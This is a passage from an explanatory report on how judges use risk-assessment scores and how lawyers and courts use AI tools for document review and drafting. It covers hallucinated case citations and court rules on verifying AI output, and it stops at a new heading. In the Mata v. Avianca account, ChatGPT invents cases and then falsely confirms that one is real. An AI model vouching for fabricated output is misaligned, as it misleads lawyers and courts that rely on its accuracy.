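The tool was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.579 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built from much more information, including race, did little better, at 0.591. They point out that prediction is unusually hard here because the people being ranked are already similar, since all have committed nonviolent offences and none has a violent record. Even so, among those who stayed out of custody, the reconviction rate was about 14 percentage points higher in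 the top tenth of scores than in the bottom tenth. But a judge who had read the file may already have known most of what the score conveyed.

### Whom judges spared

The remaining explanation is that judges wanted something other than the lowest possible crime rate. In the appendix, Stevenson and Doleac compare the sentences of people with the same risk score and guideline sentence. They also adjust for differences between judges and for their own machine-learning prediction of risk. If judges cared only about the risk those measures captured, personal characteristics should make no further difference to the sentence.

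| Defendant | Sentence compared with otherwise similar people |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

Most of this looks like mercy. A judge may hesitate to separate a mother from her children, or may think that someone without a job sold drugs out of need. The leniency towards young people is the largest effect and weakens the tool most, since youth is among its strongest predictors of reoffending. Youth raises a defendant's risk score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because young people are more impulsive and many grow out of crime. A judge who diverts a 20-year-old with a high score has probably not misjudged the risk. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies overestimated judges' errors by overlooking mercy as a motive.

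Although judges softened the effect of the score, young defendants were still worse off with the tool than without it. Relative to older defendants, their chance of going into custody rose by about four percentage points and their sentences grew by about 12%.

The racial pattern is harder to defend. According to an earlier abstract of the study, judges were more likely to follow a recommendation for leniency when the defendant was White. A difference in recorded risk does not explain the longer sentences for Black defendants, because the machine-learning prediction already took race into account. Unrecorded facts about the cases, differences in plea bargaining, or bias might explain part of the gap.

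The score itself also favoured White defendants, who were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence to be classed as low risk. This was mainly because of differences in earlier imprisonment, employment, sex and marital status. Yet racial disparities across the state did not measurably change when the tool was introduced, probably because sentencing was already unequal without it. The estimates are too imprecise to exclude a 12% increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to White defendants'. In the half of courts that responded most to the tick, Black defendants' relative sentences rose by about 17%, according to the working paper. That result deserves some caution because the researchers could identify the responsive judges only roughly, and those judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

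The working paper found no evidence that judges also departed from the score because they had spotted a risk it missed, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. It found no link between departures and a more detailed statistical prediction of risk. But that prediction used only recorded facts, so the test would not detect a judge who responded well to something no form asks about.

### Judges used the tool less over time

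The tool's influence shrank over time, whereas it would be expected to grow if judges had come to rely on the tool without thinking. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Training and novelty may have drawn attention to the tool at first, or judges may have tried it and decided that it gave them little useful information.

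Surveys of Virginia judges fit either account. About half said they always or almost always considered the tool's result, while 38% relied primarily on their judicial experience. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) reports that 29% were very familiar with the tool and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar. One judge told Garrett and Monahan, "I also don't go to psychics." *Assessing Risk*, an article about the same research, points out that Virginia publishes the instrument, so secrecy cannot explain these responses.

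How judges use risk scores also depends on the alternatives to jail available to them. Stevenson and Doleac cite evidence that judges are more likely to divert low-risk defendants in counties that offer an alternative such as mental health treatment. Where there is none, a judge may agree entirely with the assessment and still impose a jail term, which researchers who count overrides would record as a rejection of the tool.

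### What strict adherence would have done

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. The answer depends on what counts as following them, because the tool gave no guidance on sentencing people above the cutoff, and diversion from prison could still mean time in jail. They try four versions in the appendix.

| How judges sentence | Change in the chance of custody | Change for under-23s relative to older defendants |
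|---|---|---|
| As they actually did | +1 point (not significant) | +4 points |
| No custody for low-risk people; others keep their actual sentence | −19 points | +12 points |
| The same, but low-risk people facing prison get 12 months in jail | −7 points | +8 points |
| No custody for low-risk people; others get the average for their score and guideline sentence | −7 points | +16 points |
| The same, but low-risk people facing prison get 12 months in jail | +5 points | +11 points |

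The two versions that use average sentences probably understate the benefit. If a judge gives one person two years and another no time in custody, the average is one year, so the simulation counts both as going to jail. On the most natural readings, strict adherence would have brought Virginia closer to the goal it set in 1994. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that strict adherence would also have slightly raised reoffending. Their estimate assumes that prisoners would have behaved like released people with the same score.

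Young people would have fared worse relative to older people in every version. If all low-risk people stay out of custody and defendants above the cutoff keep their actual sentences, no young person gets a longer sentence, but the gap widens because fewer young people qualify for the new leniency. If low-risk people facing prison get 12 months in jail instead, those whom judges had actually treated more leniently would serve longer. If everyone above the cutoff gets an average sentence, young people lose the leniency that judges had shown them. Racial disparities changed little, with the gap in custody ranging from three points wider to two points narrower across versions.

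The judges' discretion therefore protected many young people from a score that counted their age against them, but it also left many older, low-risk people in custody, though the legislature had wanted to divert them.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation

Virginia introduced the tool and its recommendation together, so it is impossible to tell whether judges responded to the tool or to the recommendation. A reform in Kentucky allows the two to be studied separately. Court officers there already used a checklist that gave each defendant 0 to 24 points based on factors such as earlier failures to appear, pending cases and the seriousness of the charge. Within 24 hours of booking, an officer phoned a judge, described the case and could mention whether the risk level was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more). The judge then set bail in a few minutes.

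From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring did not change. Judges who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. The recommendation was deliberately lenient. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but only 32% had been getting bail without a money condition. Albright calculates that a threshold that matched judges' existing practice would have been below 4 points instead of below 14.

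Using about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, she found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail, initially 31%, rose by about 15 points relative to the trend among high-risk defendants. The change came abruptly in the month the law took effect.

Far fewer people left jail as a result than these figures suggest. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 percentage points. The typical judge overruled the recommendation about two thirds of the time. Both results can hold because many people who have to post money can find it. A judge who drops the money condition for someone who would have paid saves that person money, and perhaps a night in jail, but does not change who is free before trial.

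### Separating the recommendation from the risk level

Albright asked whether the recommendation itself influenced judges or only the information it gave them about risk. Judges could already hear the risk level before the reform, so if only the information mattered, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions.

However, officers had been free to leave the risk level out of the phone call before the new law required judges to consider it. Some judges may therefore have been responding to hearing it for the first time. To work out how much this mattered, Albright measured how much more often judges waived money bail for people just below each of the checklist's two cutoffs than for people just above it.

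| Cutoff | Gap before the reform | Gap after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

At the upper cutoff, the gap grew by 6.2 points. Part of this increase could come from the recommendation, which applied only below the cutoff, and part from judges paying more attention to the risk level. At the lower cutoff, people on both sides received the same recommendation, so the gap could widen only if judges paid more attention to the risk level, and it hardly widened. The ratio of 7.9 to 9.9 implies that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law required it.

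That leaves 20% of cases in which the level might have been new to the judge. If judges used the level in 80% of cases before the reform and it produced a gap of at most 6.5 points, using it in every case would produce a gap of at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1 points. The remaining 20% of cases would then account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, which leaves a recommendation effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges waived money bail for 16% of people just above the cutoff, so the recommendation made leniency 30% to 40% more likely in cases near the cutoff.

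The 80% could easily be somewhat wrong, because it rests on noisy estimates from less than three months of data before the reform. Albright therefore also checked the result with people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without a label that they were low risk. Judges were already waiving money bail for 66% of them before the reform, and the share still rose by about 15 percentage points.

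### Who takes the blame?

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less costly to judges. If a defendant whom a judge released commits a serious crime, the newspapers may name the judge. If a judge jails someone who would have come back to court without trouble, nobody will ever know. In her model, a judge weighs two expected costs:

- without money bail: the chance of misconduct × the blame for it
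- with money bail: the chance that the defendant stays in jail × the cost to the judge of jailing someone

Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20% and the judge would lose 100 units from the blame, so the expected loss from leniency is 20. If the expected loss from money bail is 15, the judge requires money bail. Then the legislature recommends release for people like this defendant, and the judge can say that the decision followed state policy. If that reduces the loss from blame to 70, the expected loss from leniency falls to 14 and the judge waives money bail, even though the estimated risk is still 20%.

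Conversely, a tool that recommends detention may make leniency more dangerous for an official than having no tool at all. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man freed on low bail killed someone. Those calls came partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

Virginia's second instrument, for people convicted of sex offences, gives the theory some support. It could only raise the recommended sentence. Higher scores extended the top of the guideline range further, by up to 300%. After Virginia introduced it, sentences for rape fell by about 24%. In *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score helped judges justify leniency when they feared public anger, and several judges they interviewed described the same worry. But Stevenson and Doleac also report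 a sharp rise in sentences for sexual assault. Blame alone does not explain why sentences for the two offences moved in opposite directions. One difference is that, for sexual assault, the score also entered the calculation of the guideline sentence.

Albright's evidence from Kentucky rules out the simplest alternative to her theory, that the recommendation affected judges only by informing them of the risk level, but it does not measure blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they owed the legislature some deference, or because agreeing was easier than giving a reason. They may also have learned from it how much risk the state was willing to accept, which they could not learn from a label such as "moderate". A better test would compare judges facing an election soon with those who are not, since judges facing an election have more to lose from a scandal.

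### A randomised trial

The studies in Virginia and Kentucky depend on finding good comparison groups after the event. In a randomised trial, chance decides in which cases the judge sees the assessment. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) developed methods for analysing such a trial of the PSA, the first of its kind in the field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the results the team published in 2023 and 2025. The trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges could choose a signature bond (which requires no money upfront), a small cash bond or a large cash bond.

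Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation made the choice it recommended about 70% of the time. Their decisions were no more accurate than those of judges who did not see it. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of defendants they wrongly released or the share they wrongly burdened. This held for men and women and across racial groups.

The 70% overstates the tool's influence because judges would often have chosen the same bond without it, just as the family doctors in Spain often agreed with suggestions they could not see. The tool's influence is the difference between the rates of agreement with and without the tool, which may be small.

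The researchers estimate that following the PSA's recommendations alone would have led to more mistakes than the judges made, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would not have reoffended. If so, closer compliance would have increased errors, and the judges were right to keep their discretion. A court that adopts a simple checklist therefore cannot count on the gains that researchers simulated for New York with a more complex model.

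Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The trial supports that, but it could have missed a smaller effect. About 30% of defendants had the main outcomes measured. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error for a difference in such a rate would be about four percentage points either way. The trial would probably not have detected one more mistake in every 50 cases, which would mean 2,000 more mistakes over 100,000 cases.

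### Larger effects in weaker studies

Pooled results from non-randomised studies are more favourable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review by Viljoen's team that combined 22 observational studies of risk assessment. With a tool, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower (odds ratio 0.63) and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower (0.85). If 40% of defendants would go to jail without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 means about 30% would with one. If 30% would reoffend without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.85 means about 27% would with one.

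The tools may not have caused these improvements. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen's team rated the strength of the evidence as low. Kentucky shows how such a bias can arise. The law that introduced the bail recommendation also required the police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Anyone who simply compared the jail population before and after the law would wrongly attribute the effect of the change in policing to the risk assessment. Albright avoided this by leaving out the offences that the new arrest rules covered. States often adopt a risk assessment as part of a wider effort to reduce imprisonment, so the problem is probably common.

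### Does a small effect mean a harmless tool?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that these results should calm fears of automation bias in court. They are right insofar as the results don't suggest that judges as a group hand their decisions over to a score. Judges in Virginia and Kentucky often overruled recommendations, and in Virginia the tool's influence faded with time.

The tools can harm some defendants even when the average outcome stays the same. In Virginia, the total amount of imprisonment did not change, but young people served more of it relative to older people, and public safety did not measurably improve. A defendant who goes to jail because of an unticked box gets no benefit from another defendant's probation. A statewide average can also hide harm to defendants whose judges respond most to the score. The working paper found that the racial gap widened among those judges.

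A tool can also affect how judges see a defendant without changing the average sentence much. Stevenson and Doleac describe an experiment in which practising judges read an invented case. Risk assessment widened the gap between the sentences they gave richer and poorer defendants, perhaps because it drew attention to poverty as a sign of risk.

The small effects also come largely from courts where judges could easily ignore the tool. A legislature can change that without altering the score by requiring a written reason for every departure from the tool's recommendation, counting departures when a judge comes up for reappointment, or moving the threshold at which the tool recommends release. Albright cites a study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where officers use a risk assessment to decide whether to detain immigrants. Release rates fell by half after the agency stopped its tool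 from recommending release. The agency changed the predictions at the same time, so the missing recommendation may not account for the whole drop. Still, nobody could have predicted a drop that large from a trial in which judges were free to disregard the score.

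## Who checks the work when lawyers and judges use AI to read and write?

Much of what lawyers and judges ask AI to read or write is easier to check than a risk score, because anyone can reread a document or look up whether a case exists, while a judge cannot look up what a defendant will do next. But checking takes time, and each person who could do it may assume that somebody else already has.

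Lawyers first used AI on a large scale to find documents. In a lawsuit, each side usually has to give the other the relevant documents it holds, a stage called discovery in the United States and disclosure in England. A large company may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some of the documents, train a classifier on them, and read the rest in the order it ranks them, starting with those most likely to be relevant. In a version called continuous active learning, the classifier keeps learning from the lawyers' decisions and reorders the unread documents. When relevant documents become rare, the lawyers stop and set the rest aside unread.

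To estimate what they have missed, they read a random sample of the discards. Suppose a company has 500,000 documents. Its lawyers read the top 60,000, confirm 40,000 as relevant, reject 20,000 and leave 440,000 unread. They then read 2,200 of the discards and find 11 relevant ones. That is 0.5%, which suggests that the whole discard pile contains about 2,200. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found:

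40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 2,200) ≈ 95%

Eleven is a small number to base an estimate on. Allowing for chance, the lawyers may have missed between about 1,100 and 3,900 documents, so recall could be between 91% and 97%.

A bigger error could lie among the 20,000 documents that the lawyers read and rejected. If 5,000 of those were relevant after all, recall would be much lower:

40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 2,200 + 5,000) ≈ 85%

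No sample of the discards would reveal this, because the 5,000 are in a different pile. The people who read the sample also make mistakes. If they overlook a third of the relevant documents, the sample contained 16 or 17 rather than the 11 they found, and the discards contain about 3,300. The lawyers' labels are used to train the classifier, decide what the other side receives and measure the result. A mistaken idea of what counts as relevant can therefore affect every stage without lowering the reported recall.

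### How well people find documents

Long before they had classifiers, lawyers overestimated how much their searches found. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron reported on a lawsuit over a train accident in which the lawyers wanted to find at least 75% of the relevant documents. They believed they had done so, but their keyword searches had found about 20%.

Even when reviewers read every document, they disagree about which ones are relevant. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, collect figures on overlap, which is the number of documents both reviewers call relevant divided by the number at least one of them does. In a 2010 study, two teams re-reviewed documents from a US Department of Justice investigation, and each team's overlap with the original review was about 16%. In other comparisons between professional reviewers,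 the overlap was 30% to 35%. When a state archivist judged the same documents twice, the overlap between his earlier and later decisions was 60% to 81%.

Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack made an influential case for technology-assisted review in 2011. They used results from a 2009 evaluation in which teams searched 569,034 emails for several topics. Relevant emails made up at most 1.5% of the collection. On average, assisted reviews found 77% of the relevant emails, compared with 59% for manual reviews. The assisted reviews came from two of the most successful teams, one of them Cormack's own, so the results better indicate what experts can achieve with the method than what a typical law firm would get.

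Courts accepted the method soon afterwards. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, became the first US judge to approve it in a written opinion. The High Court in London followed in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016). By October 2025, official guidance for judges in England and Wales listed it among the AI tools that lawyers had long used "without difficulty", according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*.

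### When an LLM reads the documents

Instead of labelling documents themselves, lawyers can describe in a prompt what counts as relevant and have an LLM label every document. In June 2026 the US law firm Redgrave published a comparison of an LLM tool, aiR, with an older classifier, RAL, on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. An expert reviewed a random sample of 1,000 documents and considered 73 relevant. Of those 73, aiR found 88% and RAL found 64%.

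Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and found that the two figures measured different things. A team of junior contract lawyers had read the documents that RAL selected and kept only those they thought relevant, whereas nobody had filtered aiR's selections. The junior lawyers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no tool could have scored much above 65% once they had filtered its selections. Treating both tools alike reverses the result:

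| | Recall with aiR (LLM) | Recall with RAL (classifier) |
|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers filter the tool's selections | 59.5% | 64% |
| Nobody filters them | 88% | 97% |

The second row makes the classifier look better than it was, because RAL had selected 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection, and so was likely to miss very little. The LLM reached 88% by selecting a little over a fifth. Cormack and Grossman accept that using RAL without the filter would probably cost too much to be reasonable. Their better evidence comes from another classifier, S-CAL, which was trained on the junior lawyers' decisions on only 2,000 documents and performed about as well as the LLM. However, they developed S-CAL themselves, and the sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the comparison could miss a fairly large difference.

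S-CAL's selections overlapped slightly more with the expert's (36%) than did those of the junior lawyers who had trained it (32%). If that difference is real, S-CAL may have averaged out the lawyers' careless mistakes, much as the model that imitated New York's bail judges seemed to remove some of their errors. It could not have corrected a misunderstanding that all the lawyers shared. The LLM had the highest overlap with the expert, 42%, when its selections included only the documents it rated clearly responsive.

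All of this is based on one set of documents and one attempt at writing prompts. The opioid litigation was also so widely reported that an LLM may have learned about it in training, an advantage it would not have in an ordinary commercial dispute.

### What the other side can inspect

The party that holds the documents normally chooses how to search them. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), Judge Peck refused to make the city use technology-assisted review, although he thought it was the better method. The other party usually sees only the documents it receives, so it has little direct evidence of what is missing.

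US courts have differed on how much of the other side's review a party requesting documents may see. In *Da Silva Moore*, the defendant agreed to show the plaintiffs the documents it used to train the classifier, including irrelevant ones. In a 2013 case about Biomet's hip implants, the court decided it could not order the company to identify its training documents. Judge Peck pointed out in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) that estimating recall, looking for obvious gaps in the documents handed over, and sampling those classified as irrelevant are other ways to test a review.

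In the example of 500,000 documents, an opponent who asked only about the discards would learn nothing about the 5,000 relevant documents that the lawyers had read and rejected. A random sample of 400 from the rejected pile would contain about 100 of these relevant documents. A senior lawyer who did not know the earlier labels could probably read all 400 in a day.

With LLM review, an opponent might also ask for the prompt, since it does for the LLM what labelled examples do for a classifier. Redgrave shared its data with Cormack and Grossman but kept its prompts confidential. Without the prompt, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model missed a document by mistake or because a lawyer described what to look for too narrowly.

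### How an invented case gets past several people

When lawyers use an LLM to write, it may invent a case with a convincing name, court and quotation. This error is called a hallucination. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief, and a colleague signed it without checking the cases. The airline's lawyers could not find several of them and told the court. When the judge ordered copies, the two lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had generated. The lawyer who did the research had asked the chatbot whether one of the cases was real, and it had replied that it was. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

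The High Court in London heard two such cases together in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025). In one of them, the client had done the legal research with AI tools and the solicitor relied on it without checking it. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that lawyers who file invented cases could face proceedings for contempt of court.

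A lawyer can also repeat an invented case without choosing to use a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 *Guardian* report that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

Several checkers should be able to stop nearly all of these errors if each one looks up every citation. Suppose three people each caught 80% of the invented cases that reached them. Of 1,000 invented cases, the first person would miss 200, the second would miss 40 of those, and the third would miss 8. If the second and third people trusted the first instead of checking, all 200 would get through. Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own citation adds less than looking it up, because the second answer comes from the same model that made the mistake.

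The opposing lawyer has the best reason to check a citation, since discrediting it may win the point. This check is weaker when one side has no lawyer or when both sides are short of time.

### How often it happens

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the best-known database of these cases. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell that year from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 so far and was on pace for about 200, though Charlotin may not yet have found all the recent decisions. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not many cases "all things considered".

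He may be right, given how many documents lawyers file. But his database can only include cases where somebody noticed the problem and a court mentioned it. An invented case is relatively easy to notice because a search for it finds nothing, but somebody has to read a real case to find out that a brief misdescribes it. If better models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the database's count will fall faster than the actual number of errors.

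Counts for Britain are smaller. The barrister Matthew Lee had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by 28 October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *England and Wales Courts*). The *Guardian* reports that most of that year's AI errors came from people without legal qualifications who were representing themselves, often in employment tribunals. Professional discipline cannot deter them because they are not licensed to practise law.

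It can also be unclear whether AI caused the error. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted she had not checked enough but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a commercial tracker listed the case as an AI incident, although the court had not determined where the citations came from.

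### What professional rules demand

The Nebraska court removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. It did not need to know whether AI was involved, because lawyers must verify their authorities whatever tools they use. This rule is easy to enforce because anyone can establish that a case does not exist. If a court punished only undisclosed AI use, it would have to prove what happened on the lawyer's computer.

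The American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand the abilities and limits of the tools they use and to check the output, with the level of care depending on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses an LLM to suggest lines of argument may need to check less than one who copies its citations into a brief. Under the duty of supervision, managers must set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff follow them.

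The judges in *Ayinde* also put responsibility on managers. They concluded that guidance alone had not been enough, and told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take practical steps. They said the court would ask in future cases whether those leaders had done so. A firm could, for example, require one named person other than the author to open every cited case before filing, so that colleagues could not each assume somebody else had checked.

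Lawyers and judges cannot check evidence by looking up citations. Bot Mutiny describes an assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked it to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. No database can show whether the resulting words were hers. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but dismissed the offender's application to challenge his four-year sentence. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, recommended requiring witnesses and experts to declare any use of AI in preparing their evidence. A declaration would at least let the other side know what to ask about in cross-examination.

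### Do AI drafts improve lawyers' work?

Experiments suggest that AI can make legal work faster and better, so a ban would have drawbacks. In 2025 Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues published a randomised trial in which law students completed six tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. They used OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or no AI. Both tools raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent.

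The tools differed in how many mistakes they introduced. Vincent retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them, and the work of students who used it contained about as many hallucinations as the work of students without AI. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some hallucinations. The choice of tool can therefore prevent some errors before anyone checks the draft. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (Digital Journal, June 2026), an AFP report, found that people who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots.

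Unlike the experiments with physicians, the trial did not plant errors in the drafts, so it cannot show how often a lawyer would catch a wrong statement of law. It also cannot show whether lawyers would check less carefully after months of good drafts. The participants were students working on exercises, without a client or a filing deadline.

### When the error is in the judgment

Judges and their staff make the same mistakes, and the consequences can be worse because a judgment takes effect unless someone challenges it. In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors, including invented quotations. The judges later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern working for Neals had used ChatGPT and a law clerk working for Wingate had used Perplexity.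 In both courts, the draft had gone out before the usual review.

*Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern* (Pandit and Zaffar, 2026) describes a land dispute in Andhra Pradesh, India, in which the trial judge cited four precedents in ruling on objections to a survey. The precedents were AI fabrications, as Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* notes.

India's Supreme Court took a much harder line in an insolvency case on 2 July 2026. It set aside a company law tribunal's order that had relied on invented precedents, along with an appeal tribunal's order in the same case. Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court declares zero tolerance to citing fake AI-generated judgments* that the court called it misconduct for a lawyer to cite such material without verifying it and "a serious lapse" for a judge to rely on it. The court also asked the Bar Council of India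 to draw up principles and disciplinary measures. The tribunal had two weeks to decide the case again, according to *SC Zero Tolerance for AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (2026).

Under the ruling, courts must set aside a decision if even "an iota" of invented material entered the reasoning. This gives judges a strong reason to check, but a party who deserved to win could lose a correct judgment because of one fake citation on a minor point. The Nebraska court's remedy, removing the false citations and the arguments attached to them, does less damage to the rest of the case. It is harder to apply to a judgment, though, because a reader cannot always tell how much a precedent influenced the judge.

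### England and Wales: verify every output

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026. It calls its approach "cautious but positive" and states that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". The statement is for the senior judges and officials who decide which tools to adopt. Separate guidance on daily use, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), covers clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff as well as judges. Including support staff is useful because the American errors began with an intern and a clerk.

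The main safeguard is the judge's personal responsibility. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* reports that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. A steering group under the lead judge for AI must assess new tools and uses before they go ahead.

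The work needed to verify an AI output depends on the task. A judge can check a citation in a minute, and can check a doubtful line of a transcript against the recording. To check a summary fully, the judge has to read the original, so the summary saves little time. This matters because the courts have piloted AI for summaries, chronologies and document analysis, and the guidance treats summarising as a suitable use but warns against using AI for legal research and analysis, as Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* explains. A judge who checks only the statements in a summary can catch false ones but not omissions.

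The pilots have tested how much human checking the tools need. Courts could keep measuring this after adopting the tools by having staff compare a random sample of summaries with the full documents, much as lawyers check a sample of the documents they discard. Courts could then estimate how often a tool leaves out something important, which no individual judge could work out from a few cases.

### India's draft regulations

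India's proposals are more detailed but not yet in force. The Supreme Court of India published its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) for comment on 3 June. The regulations would take effect in each court only when the relevant chief justice issued a notification. They were still a draft on 24 November, when the Hindi newspaper Jagran covered them.

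The draft makes AI strictly subordinate to human judgment. It would ban judicial outcomes that rest on AI output alone. It would also ban using AI to score bail or reoffending risk or to judge a witness's credibility. No authority could relax these bans. Officers who used AI would be solely accountable for their decisions and could not blame a wrong one on a hallucination or an opaque system.

The draft's rule on checking is less strict than the English statement's. It requires "reasonable care" to verify AI output before use, but lets the responsible officer skip verification for reasons recorded in writing. This waiver should not excuse a judge from thinking independently about a verdict or sentence, which one of the absolute bans covers, but it might apply to a list of precedents. If it does, a judge could skip the check and rely on an invented case without breaking the regulations, even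 though the Supreme Court said a month after the draft that such a judgment must be set aside. The draft also sets no standard for the written reason. In Kentucky, where judges had to give a reason for departing from the bail recommendation, a couple of words were enough.

Another provision would encourage adoption by having courts presume in favour of responsible AI use and requiring anyone who refused permission for a tool to record their reasons. Refusing a tool and skipping its verification would therefore both require a written explanation, although only skipping verification increases the risk of error.

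The draft would give courts and litigants more information than they usually have now. Parties and their lawyers would have to declare AI use in any document they filed, and a court could require them to say which system they had used, how much it had contributed and how they had checked the result. Courts would have to tell the parties when an AI tool had materially helped manage the case or analyse documents in a way that might affect the proceedings. A litigant who knew that a tool had translated a key document, for example, could ask someone to compare the translation with the original.

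Each court would also keep a register of its AI tools and their known failures, and audit every tool at least once a year. Courts would do these audits in-house and could not give the code or data to an outside body to audit elsewhere. Litigants could challenge an error in their own case, but they would depend on the court's own auditors to discover that a tool was making the same error in thousands of other cases.

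## How do workload, targets and job roles change a tool's effect?

In the early 1980s, two community hospitals in Massachusetts started using the same kind of CT scanner, a machine that combines X-rays from many angles into images of slices through the body. Within a year, their radiology departments were dividing the work differently. Stephen Barley, who studies organisations, explained how this happened in *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986). He observed both departments for about a year, beginning before the scanners were in use, and recorded what staff said and did during examinations. He wanted to know who made the decisions: the radiologists, the physicians who interpret the images, or the technologists, who operate the machines.

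At one hospital, called Suburban in the study, the technologists who ran the CT scanner knew more about CT than most of the radiologists did. Radiologists who expected to give instructions ended up asking questions, which was awkward for both sides. The radiologists began to stay away from the scanner, and the technologists took over most routine decisions. At the other hospital, Urban, the technologists were new to CT. Radiologists gave them detailed orders and sometimes took over the controls, so the technologists learned to wait for instructions, which made them look incapable. The technologists later became more independent, but Urban's radiologists still made more of the decisions than Suburban's did.

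Talking About Organizations' *Institution and Action*, a guide to Barley's article, describes a continuous loop in which established patterns influence how people act and their actions gradually change the patterns. Barley's article is about scanners, which do not recommend anything, so it is only indirect evidence about AI advice. But an AI tool, like a scanner, can give some staff knowledge or tasks that used to belong to others, and two hospitals that buy the same software may end up working differently.

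### Nurses who turned a score into action

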